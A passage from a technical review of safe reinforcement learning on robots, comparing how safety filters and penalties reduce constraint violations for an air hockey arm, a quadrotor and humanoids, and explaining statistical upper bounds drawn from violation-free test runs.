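The hardware test used a seven-joint arm that had to shoot an air hockey puck into a goal without hitting the table. Its constraints covered the joint positions and the heights and positions of several parts of the arm. Liu and colleagues first trained the policy in simulation, where it scored in 87 percent of attempts. On the real table it scored in only 12 percent. They estimated that training from scratch on the robot would take over 100 hours, so they continued from the simulated policy:

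1. The robot played 100 episodes with the policy unchanged.
2. They retrained the critic on these data, because its estimates from simulation did not match the real table.
3. The robot then trained for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, updating the policy after each episode while a second robot put the puck back.

The success rate was lower after the first 500 episodes than at the start, but it later rose to 71 percent, compared with 30 percent for a conventional planner. The largest constraint violation was close to zero in the evaluations, which took place every 500 episodes and lasted 100 episodes each.

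This is the strongest hardware evidence in the group for safe learning on a complex robot, but it comes from one training run that started with a competent policy. The violation figure covers only the evaluations, not the training episodes between them. If the simulated violation rate of 0.1 percent of episodes also applied to the real robot, about three of the 3,000 training episodes would have contained a violation. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 extension of ATACOM, returned to simulation for its three main tasks, two of which were versions of air hockey.

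### A quadrotor that trained with a safeguard in simulation

The quadrotor experiments show how much a safeguard can reduce violations during training, although the drone trained entirely in simulation. *Safety Filtering While Training* combined PPO with a predictive safety filter, a penalty on the filter's corrections, and a check that each episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The drone had to follow a figure-eight whose ends lay outside the permitted area.

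In the main simulation, training without the safeguard violated a constraint in 82.8 percent of steps. The best penalty for violations lowered this to 67.0 percent, and the full method lowered it to 0.22 percent, an average of one violating step about every nine seconds at 50 Hz. The remaining violations came from the filter's soft constraints, which ensured that it always had a solution. Tests after training had no violations with the filter on.

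For the real drone, the researchers trained new policies in a more realistic simulator with added noise. With the same penalty weight, 6.3 percent of training steps violated the constraints, compared with 47.7 percent without the safeguard. The task and the model had also changed, so noise may not explain the whole increase from 0.22 percent. But the 6.3 percent rate is probably the better indication of how often the drone would violate the constraints if it trained in the real world with this safeguard.

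The real drone then flew five times with each policy, always with the filter on. The average return, out of a possible 375, was 316.1 for the policy trained with the filter, 311.7 for the one trained with only a penalty for violations, and 263.5 for the one trained with neither. Training with the filter therefore improved tracking by just 1.4 percent over training with only a penalty. The published flight results measure tracking and smoothness, so they give little evidence of how often the real drone left the permitted area.

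### Removing the safeguard after training

Yang and colleagues use the safeguard only in training. They argue that noisy state estimates make an explicit filter hard to run on a real humanoid, and that a policy can learn to behave safely without one. During training, a barrier function corrects each unsafe action, and the reward penalizes proposals that violate the barrier condition or need a large correction. With one constraint at a time, the correction follows the formula given earlier for a single linear constraint.

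They tested this on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained only with the filter depended on it completely. A policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did well without the filter, but only 0.8 percentage points better than one trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter's benefits were clearer during training, which was faster and had no safety violations, and at deployment when the filter stayed on.

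In the quadrotor study, the researchers also switched the filter off in simulation. The return of a policy trained with a moderate penalty on corrections fell from 214.1 to 31.2. With a penalty ten times as strong, the return stayed at 210.7, but the drone still violated constraints.

On a real G1 humanoid, Yang and colleagues' policy avoided obstacles even when the operator steered it straight at them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, while a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. These tests show that the behavior carries over to hardware, but Yang and colleagues do not report the number of attempts or failures, so readers cannot calculate a safety rate. Turning the filter off also removes any guarantee.

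### Adding a safeguard to a finished humanoid policy

Muraccioli and colleagues instead added the safeguard only after training. Violations on the real H1 fell from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, but this reduction looks less impressive when broken down by type of violation.

| Limit | Violations per second, policy alone | With the safeguard, torque version | With the safeguard, acceleration version |
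|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all of the improvement came from torque limits, which the safeguard can enforce directly because it chooses the torque. Joint velocity also depends on how the real robot responds, so errors in the model matter much more. One version of the safeguard reduced velocity violations by about a quarter, and the other had more violations than the policy alone. The robot walked for only about a minute with each version, so these differences may not be reliable.

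The real Kinova arm was easier to safeguard because its base was fixed and the controller could command precise torques at 1,000 Hz. When the researchers gave the policy the wrong reference position, the unprotected arm exceeded a joint limit and its own safety system shut it down. With the safeguard, the arm stayed within the limits.

A humanoid can respect every joint limit and still fall. In 200 simulated trials by Muraccioli and colleagues with an aggressive speed command, the safeguard eliminated the constraint violations, but every run ended in a fall, after a median of about three seconds. On uneven ground, the safeguard's quadratic program sometimes had no solution. The researchers then tried two fallbacks, one that damped the joints and one that returned control to the original policy with limited torque. They found no significant difference in how long the robot stayed up.

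### Fine-tuning a humanoid with the safeguard on

Mohnot and colleagues studied why a safeguard can work badly with a policy that has already been trained. Their policies make a humanoid follow a reference motion, which may pass through an obstacle. When the safeguard keeps the robot's hand out of the obstacle, the policy detects that the hand is behind the reference and pushes it forward again, which can make the whole body shake. The policy also has no information about the obstacle until a correction occurs, and it was never trained to keep the robot balanced while a safeguard alters its commands.

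CoFiT continues training in simulation with the safeguard on. It describes the nearest constraint to the policy, including the distance to it, the speed of approach, and which changes in the action would move the robot away from it. The policy also receives a history of recent constraints and corrections. Three penalties discourage unsafe proposals, large corrections and use of the soft constraint. The third is useful because the policy can get further past a soft constraint by proposing more extreme actions, without necessarily causing a larger correction.

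In simulation, a policy based on a system called TWIST2 violated the constraint 19.31 percent of the time when trained with the safeguard alone. Adding the description of the constraint and the histories reduced this to 5.01 percent, and adding the penalties reduced it to 1.71 percent. With another policy, SONIC, the full method reduced the time in violation only from 14.20 to 11.27 percent. These figures are averages over three training runs, with 2,048 test episodes each.

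A real G1 robot had to reach toward a basketball while the reference motion passed through the protected region around the ball. Motion capture cameras located the ball, and a buffer of about 4 cm allowed for differences between simulation and reality. The safeguard was on in all trials, including those of the comparison policies, which had trained for longer in simulation but without it. Each row covers ten trials, though a logging failure removed one SONIC trial with CoFiT from the first two averages.

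| Policy | Time in violation | Tracking error | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, trained without the safeguard | 46.85% | 9.38 cm | 5 of 10 |
| TWIST2, CoFiT | 8.13% | 7.55 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC, trained without the safeguard | 7.64% | 5.45 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC, CoFiT | 5.24% | 12.17 cm | 0 of 10 |

The difference in emergency stops for TWIST2 would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time if the policies were equally prone to them. For SONIC, a small reduction in violation time more than doubled the tracking error. In the first row, the robot was in violation almost half the time with a barrier-based safeguard running, so adding a safeguard at the end may not prevent frequent violations. Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional guarantee, because model error, fixed control intervals and the soft constraint can still cause violations.

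### What a number of clean test runs shows

If each run has the same probability r of a violation and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of r for which this probability is 5 percent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n.

A violation rate above the bound would have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing at least one violation. The bound is therefore the highest plausible rate, not the best estimate.

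| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% |

Ten trials without an emergency stop, as with CoFiT, are thus compatible with a stop rate of one in four. Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials per condition on their arm, and every run with the safeguard was free of collisions. For a single condition, that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 14 percent. Their main comparison contained 12 such conditions, or 240 runs, which would lower the bound to 1.2 percent if the collision rate were the same in all of them. Safety rates also need to be reported with success rates. With ordinary training data, one of the two policies completed only 5 percent of its tasks, even though the safeguard prevented every collision.

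Large simulated tests give much tighter bounds, but they can still miss rare failures. If the true violation rate is 0.05 percent, or five in 10,000 episodes, a test of 4,096 runs has about a 13 percent chance of finding no violations. FAITH's walking test had two violations in 4,096 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15 percent on the violation rate.

The calculation needs independent runs, not control steps. A robot at 50 Hz takes 3,000 steps in one minute, but those steps share the same floor, calibration and battery charge, so a clean minute is much weaker evidence than 3,000 clean runs. The future runs must also come from the same distribution as the tests. A bound from a simulator doesn't account for a worn brake if the simulator doesn't model it.

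A policy that is still learning breaks this last condition even if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Each update can lead the robot into new states or make the policy push harder against the safeguard. Suppose a policy completes 3,000 episodes without a violation, then discovers a faster route where one episode in 20 ends in a collision. The earlier episodes gave a bound of 0.1 percent, but the risk is now 50 times as high. A clean training record shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk was at or below the bound in at least some episodes, and it does not limit the risk of the next policy.

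A proof that covers every possible proposal avoids this problem, as long as its assumptions hold on the robot. Without one, an engineer can freeze the policy, test it and then resume training, but must restart the count of clean episodes after each update. At the air hockey robot's pace, 3,000 clean episodes would take about a day and support a bound of 0.1 percent for that one policy.
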